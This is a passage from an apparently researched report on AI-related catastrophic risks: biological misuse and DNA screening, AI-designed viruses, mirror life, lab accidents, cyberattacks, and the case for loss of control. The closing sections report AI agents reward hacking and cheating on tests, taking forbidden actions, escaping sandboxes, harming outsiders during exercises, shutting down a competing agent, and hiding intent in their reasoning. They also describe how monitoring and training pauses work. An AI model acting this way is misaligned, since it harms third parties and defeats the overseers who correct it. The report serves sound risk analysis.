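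If thousands of Americans could already carry out such an attack and none has, then capable people almost never want to, and adding more of them should raise the risk only slowly. If only a few dozen could, their restraint is very weak evidence of what a larger and less carefully selected group would do, and AI could multiply the number of capable people many times over. Montague's low figure may be reassuring about today, but it gives more reason to worry about how AI might change that number.

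Attacks can also fail for practical reasons. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. The same material could have killed hundreds or even thousands if the cult had carried out its original plan. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the case shows that making a weapon is only part of an attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work. AI agents may help attackers most with operations, because they are already good at planning and logistics. The Active Site trial did not test this kind of help.

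Automated laboratories could make manual skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still had to set it up, prepare its supplies and deal with equipment failures. The demonstrations covered only DNA and RNA, and the published results don't show that a beginner could use the system for dangerous work. But Teran estimates that laboratories may need no human in the loop within a decade, which falls within the period to 2036. Attacks are rare for several reasons, and the need for manual skill is probably the one that will weaken most by then.

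### Misuse that companies have disclosed

AI companies can see some of what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes it is the first to publish such evidence. It banned the accounts and withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

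The people involved were working scientists, some on state-funded projects, in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their research could have served medicine as well as weapons, and the help they received ranged from editing documents to real research assistance. The company also separately checked one month's activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

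News reports made the cases sound more definite. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "potential plots", but also quoted Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* said the cases "provide evidence of capability", a phrase that in the original refers to tests of the models in controlled settings.

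Anthropic says the five cases do not show an imminent threat. They support Amodei's warning about people who already have skills more than his warning about average people. None involved a lone beginner with a grudge, but companies see only some of what people do with AI models. They can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, and a careful attacker would not reveal a motive.

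### Safeguards in AI models

Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It can no longer say this with confidence about its current models, so it has put stronger restrictions on the most capable ones. In a risk report, Anthropic lists its layers of protection, which include real-time conversation filters, later monitoring, limits on access, rewards for reporting flaws, and security against model theft.

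Evidence on how well safeguards work is mixed. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting relevant information despite the safeguards. In Anthropic's more recent cases, filters reliably blocked the kinds of research they were designed to block. But they can't distinguish a drug developer from a weapons designer when both ask the same question, so stricter filters would also block many legitimate scientists.

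To reduce the risk of misuse, Anthropic offers its models' most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

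Most of these controls don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The problem extends to biological design tools. Chan and colleagues describe an assessment of 57 leading tools that found 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The best open-weight language models are less capable than the best proprietary ones, but they keep improving, so safeguards on proprietary models mostly delay access to a given ability.

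The delay is still worth having if governments and companies use it to prepare. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent, because recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Safeguards also remain useful against people who lack the patience or knowledge to set up their own model.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, bioengineering researcher Kaelber (2026) thinks stronger chatbot safeguards will do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the most important AI models for biology are specialized design tools. In his view, these tools already let moderately skilled people make some changes to existing viruses. Attackers would still need physical supplies, however, and he thinks controlling those supplies matters more than controlling chatbots.

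### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check who their customers are and whether the ordered sequence is dangerous. This screening works whether the buyer got advice from a proprietary model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It was voluntary for years, but on November 5, 2026, the US government made it a requirement for the research it funds, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending around October 11, 2027.

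Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, and hoped that suppliers would start screening all their customers.

The requirement doesn't currently cover privately funded buyers. In the commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks Congress to extend screening to these buyers and says suitable legal text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the idea has unusually good prospects, with support from both parties and industry, although congressional gridlock could still stop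 it.

Suppliers abroad also matter. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. That incentive is strongest for large suppliers, and a small one with no American customers would have little reason to change.

The biorisk experts put the annual risk with safeguards at 0.4%, assuming mandatory screening in the major economies and well-protected proprietary models. The November policy meets only part of the first condition, and the spread of open-weight models makes the second harder to meet. Their 0.4% estimate therefore does not apply to current rules.

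Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that screening is necessary but is only one measure among many, according to 王. She wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness. Kaelber considers the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses the most important defense, because he expects the near-term AI threat to resemble natural outbreaks and older weapons programs. Vaccines and prepared hospitals take longer to build than a chatbot filter, but they would also help against natural or accidental epidemics.

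## Newly designed organisms and laboratory accidents

An attacker using AI would probably start from a known virus. Biologists are also learning to make organisms that have never existed in nature, and these could do harm even if nobody intended it. Some, such as viruses with AI-designed genomes, have already been made, while others, such as mirror life, are still hypothetical. Laboratory accidents are an older danger, but automation and cheaper equipment could change how often they happen.

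### What biological design tools do

Some biological design tools make predictions about molecules the user already has in mind. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and the third version also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. With other tools, the user names a target and the tool proposes a protein that should attach to it. Evo, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, handles whole genomes. It resembles a language model but was trained on DNA instead of text, so it can continue a stretch of DNA much as a chatbot continues a sentence.

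These tools are most reliable on biology similar to their training data. According to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, the data cover common proteins and well-studied organisms far better than rare ones. Predictions about unfamiliar biology are therefore poor, which limits both medical breakthroughs and misuse. Of the 21 experts Teran consulted, some found genome models like Evo revolutionary and others found them underwhelming.

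The tools have improved most in how often their designs work. For proteins that attach to a chosen target, Kaelber puts the best success rate at about one in a thousand in 2022 and one in two in 2025. At those rates, a laboratory would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 for a 95% chance of at least one success, but only five in 2025. That brings such projects within reach of small teams. New tools also don't stay exclusive for long. Boltz-1, a free competitor to AlphaFold 3, came out six months after it with similar abilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train.

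### Viruses with AI-designed genomes

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues announced that AI had designed complete genomes for working bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They used a natural phage called ΦX174 as their template (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). Its genome has 5,386 letters and codes for 11 proteins. The genome of *E. coli*, the bacterium it infects, is about 850 times as long.

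The models generated about 700,000 candidate genomes, according to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026). The team built 285 of them, and 16 worked. Other accounts give the number built as 302, but both figures put the success rate between 5% and 6%. That rate applies only to the most promising candidates, because the researchers had already discarded more than 99.9% of the genomes the models generated.

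Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that some of the 16 phages killed *E. coli* faster than the natural phage did. Mixtures of them also overcame three strains that ΦX174 could not kill alone. One phage uses a protein from a distant relative to package its DNA. But according to Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, all 16 are more than 90% similar to known phages. In a genome this short, that allows at most about 540 changed letters.

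These phages are a long way from a virus that is dangerous to people. They can't infect human cells, and the researchers kept viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of the training data. ΦX174 is also exceptionally well understood. Its genome was the first DNA genome to be sequenced, in 1977, and another team rebuilt it from synthetic DNA in 2003. In 2026 a third group measured the effect of every possible single change to it, according to *Собрать и объяснить* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026). The designs were also easy to test, because a working phage leaves a clear spot in a dish of bacteria, but no such test can show whether a virus would spread between people.

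In March 2025, six months before the phage results, the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could design simple structures, such as single molecules, but not a new virus. Strictly speaking, this is still true, because the phages' genomes, though new, are variations on a natural one. Kaelber wrote as recently as October 2026 that AI tools cannot invent viruses "from whole cloth". But AI can now write a working genome for a very small virus when a well-studied relative serves as a guide.

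A newer project shows how much easier the task becomes when less of the virus has to change. Radical Numerics, a San Francisco company founded by members of the team behind Evo, used its Omnii-1 model to redesign one protein of another phage, T7. According to company figures reported by TechRadar, 69.9% of versions with 11 to 15 changes to the protein produced working phages, compared with 4.8% when the changes were random. About a third of the 6,694 versions whose activity the company could measure outperformed the original. The difference between the 69.9% and the earlier 5–6% doesn't measure how much AI improved in a year, because the earlier project rewrote whole genomes and this one redesigned a single protein.

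In October 2026 the company announced that a patient with a drug-resistant *E. coli* infection had received its phages. It has not said how the patient fared. Harvard microbiologist Michael Baym said success would be incredible but his impulse was to be skeptical, according to The Week's *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus*.

Nobody knows how quickly the tools will progress from phages to more complex viruses. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers can't predict whether the full ability to design viruses would follow the first signs of it within six months, within a year or later. They also don't know how much a model's abilities depend on what is in its training data. This matters because one of the main proposed safeguards is to restrict access to the most dangerous data. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues want tiers of access,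 like the rules that confine Ebola virus to certain laboratories.

Brian Hie, who led the Stanford work, thinks designing simple organisms would take much more work but may be possible, according to IBTimes UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*. In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warned that the ability to write viral genomes with AI had come before the rules to govern it. Outlook India's *What We Know About AI-Created Viruses Never Seen In Nature* quotes them as saying that researchers should avoid viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

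Biology may also limit how dangerous a designed virus could be. In an article that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina points to a trade-off between killing and spreading, since a virus that quickly kills its hosts has less chance to infect others. This is only a tendency, as smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread around the world for centuries.

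### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Mirror life would reverse both. No such organism exists, and scientists would have to build one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce it, because evolution works in small steps and every molecule would have to flip at once.

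In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favorites, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report, that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the 38 had previously seen such organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The warning is more credible because these scientists were arguing against work they had hoped to do.

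The argument is that immune systems, which identify bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Phages and microscopic predators, which limit ordinary bacterial populations, would have trouble attacking them for the same reason. Most antibiotics would not work either. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil or water like an invasive species.

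Doubters reply that reversed handedness would also hinder the bacteria. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a modeling study that reached a similar conclusion. British experts raised another objection at a government roundtable, summarized in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). They said a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system but also be unable to invade cells or cause disease in the usual ways. The experts could not say which effect would be stronger, and they expected some existing antibiotics to work.

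Mirror bacteria could spread even with little food, because a population grows whenever its members multiply faster than they die. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond add 50% to their numbers each day, and predators and phages kill as many as are born. Mirror bacteria might add only 10% a day for lack of food, but if 2% died each day, their numbers would double about every nine days. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without building the organism. The roundtable's experts noted that some nutrients have no handedness, that even slight growth inside a body could be harmful, and that mirror bacteria might evolve to use other food.

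The antibiotics would also help only the patients who received them, and doctors can't treat a whole ecosystem. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, one of the 38, said none of the group had found a countermeasure they thought could save the biosphere, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

The case for caution is strong even if Ellington is probably right, because mirror bacteria would have few benefits. Their main use would be to make mirror molecules for medicines, which can last longer in the body than ordinary ones. WHO expects that chemists could make enough of these molecules without mirror bacteria. The British experts were less sure, because chemists can't yet make some promising ones in bulk. But a shortage of certain drugs would matter much less than even a low chance of irreversible damage to the natural world.

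Most estimates put mirror life one to three decades away, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The British roundtable leaned toward "at least decades", partly because nobody has yet built even an ordinary cell from scratch. The 38 scientists said in December 2024 that it was at least a decade away, and WHO said the same in February 2026. The earliest possible years are therefore 2034 and 2036, so the estimates don't rule out mirror life within the next decade. They also predate most of 2026's progress in AI. George Church of Harvard University, who is more worried than most, told Harvard Magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

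Mirror life is unlikely to cause a catastrophe before 2036, but decisions made by then could determine whether anyone ever builds it. Some components already exist, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*. The board wants a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before a complete organism becomes feasible.

Experts disagree about where those lines should be. WHO reports that some would forbid mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would make a mirror cell's proteins. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would still allow useful short strands, and opposed a ban on the whole field. In July 2026, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone in the world from creating mirror life, because regulation might come too late once the first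 viable organism existed. Specialists discussed the subject again in Singapore in September. Most of these efforts have produced advice rather than law, and the British experts acknowledged that bad actors could ignore an international agreement.

### Accidental releases

Laboratories have released dangerous microbes many times. In 1978 a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox from a laboratory in the building and became the last person known to have died of it. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. In 2004 infections at a Beijing laboratory started a SARS outbreak in which nine people fell ill and one died. A leak from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019 infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that rarely kills.

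None of these accidents caused a pandemic. A laboratory accident may have caused COVID-19, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Known escapes have killed a few hundred people, but the total would be many millions if COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

A case from October 2026 shows why even a single accident can be hard to confirm. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died on October 2, and some Russian media reports blamed pneumonic plague. The authorities placed about 200 of her contacts under observation or quarantine. According to *The Plague That Never Wasn’t* (Rasmussen, 2026), they told WHO that she had died of pneumonia of unknown cause and that the laboratory had had no biosafety incident. *Russia’s plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) reported that more than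 three weeks after her death, officials had still not explained why their response was so extensive.

The Russian account may be true, but Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the real cause until 1992. Laboratories and governments that report accidents risk embarrassment or closure, so the most open countries can appear to have the worst safety records. Some infected workers also never learn where they caught a disease, especially if it is common outside the laboratory.

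The annual risk of an outbreak depends on three numbers:

outbreaks a year = laboratories × infections per laboratory per year × share of infections that start an outbreak

If 1,000 laboratories each had one infection per century, there would be ten infections a year. If one in 1,000 infections started an outbreak, there would be one outbreak per century on average. Nobody has a complete count of laboratories, and infections are underreported. If nine-tenths of infections went unreported, the true risk could be ten times the calculated one, unless the unreported infections were also less likely to spread. The chance that an infection starts an outbreak matters most for a pandemic and is the hardest number to estimate, because it varies greatly between microbes and so few large outbreaks are on record.

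The surveys of biosecurity experts don't settle the matter, because their 0.3% annual risk combines accidents with attacks.

The number of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes is growing, which makes accidents more likely, according to Hindustan Times' *The plague may have escaped from a lab in Siberia*. Automation could increase or reduce this risk. Robots don't catch diseases, so each experiment would expose fewer people. But if automation cut the exposure per experiment by 90% and made experiments cheap enough for laboratories to run 20 times as many, total exposure would double.

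Automation also removes people who might notice a mistake. Teran points out that current oversight relies on trained scientists to recognize dangerous work, and that a fully automated laboratory could design, build and test something without anyone reviewing it. Language models can add errors by giving wrong instructions for containment or disinfection. An AI system might also make a microbe more dangerous without being asked to, if the researchers set a goal that happens to reward that change. Laboratories can prevent much of this by requiring human approval before certain experiments start. This is easy to do now, but it will become harder as machines run more experiments than people can review.

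### Spread against response

Whether an outbreak becomes a catastrophe depends on how quickly it spreads and how soon people can stop it. Early in an epidemic, cases double at regular intervals.

Suppose health officials discover a new disease when 100 people have it. If cases double every five days, there will be about 100 million after 100 days. If officials had discovered it ten days earlier, they would have started with 25 cases, and every later total would be a quarter as large. Slowing the spread helps far more. If masks, tests and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only 3,200 cases after 100 days. Real epidemics slow as people become immune and more careful, but the calculation shows why the first weeks matter.

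Vaccines take longer than that. In 2020, Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of 100 days. If cases double every 20 days, an outbreak with 3,200 cases after 100 days would have more than eight million after 11 months.

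Jetelina expects AI to speed up the analysis of new viruses and the development and mass production of vaccines and treatments. Radical Numerics also has a model that it says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. In June 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, held a public meeting on AI and biological threats, and afterward made AI its sixteenth technology priority for biodefense. Its *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends spending on disease surveillance, diagnostics, treatments and ways to trace an attack to its source.

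Designing vaccines faster would not save much time by itself. Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and most of the following 11 months went to testing and manufacturing. Even an AI that designed a perfect vaccine in an hour would have brought it to the public less than a week sooner. Defenders would gain more if AI helped to shorten clinical trials or increase production, though both also depend on volunteers, regulators and factories.

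A designed virus would not face the same delays, because it copies itself as it spreads. AI could therefore help attackers and defenders equally with design and still leave defenders worse off. Defenders can offset this by preparing before an outbreak, with factories on standby, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines already tested against related viruses.

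## Cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and loss of control of AI

A vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, but a software company can send a security fix to millions of computers within a day. Attackers also work fast, so the damage from a cyberattack depends on who finds a flaw first and how soon it is fixed. LEAP's forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes of a major harm event. An AI system that people could no longer control would probably use the same hacking skills that attackers use.

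### How AI changes a cyberattack

An intruder usually looks for weak points in an organization's systems, gets in through a software flaw or by tricking an employee, moves on to more valuable machines, and then steals, locks or destroys data. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, which limited how many targets they could attack. AI agents can work on many targets at once, and language models write convincing fraudulent messages in almost any language.

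In September 2025, hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic linked them to the Chinese state in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few decision points. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also reported stealing passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down. Outsiders could check little of this account, because Anthropic published few technical details.

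The models improved quickly after that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. In April 2026, Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to cybersecurity firms so they could repair important software first. Several of the best-documented break-ins of 2026 happened while AI companies and their partners were testing models, and had no human attacker.

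### What forecasters expect cybercrime to cost

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to predict the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These came to $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert gave these forecasts:

| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
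| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Cybercrime losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The median expert forecasts for 2031 imply slower growth, at 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept growing by 27% a year, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Fast growth often slows down, but rapid AI progress wouldn't obviously cause that, so the median forecast of $70 billion for that scenario looks somewhat low. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

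Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through faked voices and videos, automated selection of victims, and personalized messages. This kind of crime takes small amounts of money from very many people. Even $93 billion in a year would fall short of LEAP's $100 billion threshold for a major harm event, which applies to damage from a single event. The forecast is therefore better evidence about ordinary fraud than about the chance of a catastrophe.

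### Whether AI favors attackers

LEAP members who predicted high losses argued that AI gives attackers an advantage. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its owner finds and fixes 95. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 - 0.8^5, or 67%.

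But this calculation assumes that the attacker's search is independent of the owner's. If both use the same AI model, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the owner has already fixed. An owner who gets the model a few months before attackers do can therefore gain an advantage. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says this happened in 2026. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei says many companies secured their systems in between. Anthropic benefits from this account, but the reasoning is sound.

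A repair also has to reach the computers that need it. Many hospitals and factories run old software that its makers no longer update, and a patch can't stop an employee from believing a faked phone call from the boss. AI probably helps defenders most when they maintain their software well and get the best models first, but it probably helps attackers against nearly everyone else. The defenders' head start ends once criminals can download an equally capable model.

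### Infrastructure failures

Power grids, payment networks and hospitals depend on software, and their operators increasingly let AI write or run parts of it. A mistake can then spread before anyone understands what went wrong. The damage is much greater when many operators rely on the same model or cloud service. Suppose 100 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given week. If their failures are independent, an average of one utility fails each week, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same week is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share the same software and the same faults, they all fail together in about one week in 100.

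Large infrastructure failures can happen without AI. In April 2025, a voltage surge shut down the power grids of Spain and Portugal within seconds, and most people had no electricity for many hours. In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service. Websites and apps around the world failed for much of the day.

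AI has contributed to smaller incidents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a software environment, which interrupted one cloud service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the permissions an engineer had given the agent. In November 2026, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that disruptions had risen again, though companies mostly insisted that nobody had attacked them. Some said AI had overloaded their systems, and others said a hurried security patch had caused a crash. The second explanation points to a problem for defenders, because AI finds flaws faster than engineers can safely test the fixes.

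None of these incidents came close to $100 billion in damage. They show that shared systems fail together, but they are weak evidence that AI makes such failures much worse. Forecasters who consider infrastructure errors a leading danger must be expecting operators to give AI far more authority than it has now.

### The argument for loss of control

In a cyberattack somebody chooses the target, and in an infrastructure failure nobody wants the harm. The argument for loss of control concerns a third possibility, that an AI system pursues something its developers never intended. It has four steps:

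1. Training can produce goals that nobody intended.
2. Capable agents can act on those goals, even when this breaks the rules.
3. People may not notice, or may be unable to stop them.
4. AI that helps to build its successors leaves people less time to react.

All four have some evidence behind them, but it is much stronger for small faults than for catastrophic ones.

### Unintended goals

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. If the grader only checks whether a program passes its tests, a model can score as well by tampering with the tests as by writing a correct program. Researchers call this reward hacking. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time and tampering always works, training will favor tampering.

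Cheating is common even in the newest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them tried to cheat without being prompted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts anything outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. AISI's automated monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. NIST, the US standards agency, also found agents cheating on tests, and people confirmed each case it reported.

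If agents cheated in only 1% of their tasks, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a day would have about 100 cases every day. According to The Decoder, the institute also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat did the same.

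Vaid then placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment with small teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second warning.

This looks more like picking up a local habit than pursuing a secret goal. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. The models differed widely. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported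 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

There is strong evidence that training produces behavior developers don't want, but much weaker evidence that it produces goals that last from one task to the next.

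### Acting outside the rules

AI agents have the technical skill to do real damage. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they can already finish some that would take a person weeks.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that models had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The models compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude entered real organizations' systems during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office. In the Anthropic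 and Meta cases, testing partners had mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Zvi, it later walked back the letter. The explanation is somewhat persuasive, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and so had reason to think that its targets were part of the exercise.

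The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain the incident there. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Both companies' tests ran under unusual conditions, and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that its public models have. Still, an agent that harms outsiders while trying to complete an exercise is dangerous even if it has no plans of its own.

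In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI behavior contrary to human intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent in a controlled experiment where several agents shared a workspace.

### Noticing and stopping

People who monitor today's AI agents can catch them misbehaving. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both went beyond its instructions and deceived people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

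Companies don't always do that monitoring. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and nobody at the company noticed until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million most suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring about the faults such a search can detect, but other incidents may have gone undetected.

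Companies also read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but this reasoning may not show the models' real aims. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for cheating that was visible in its reasoning. Under strong pressure from training, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki saying the company designs its training to avoid this.

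OpenAI's response to its own incidents shows that developers can stop their models, at least for now. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. In August it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. New monitoring tools were to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the run. A run could continue for up to an hour after the tools detected a problem, and for much longer if they missed it.

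Outside reviewers are less confident than the companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. However, it also states that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

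According to Zvi, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was low but questioned the report's methods. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report, so it gives Anthropic's rating limited support.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may soon improve faster because it now helps build new AI systems. If a system could design its own successor without human help, and that successor could do the same, progress might speed up with each generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

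The best evidence that the process has begun is METR's November finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

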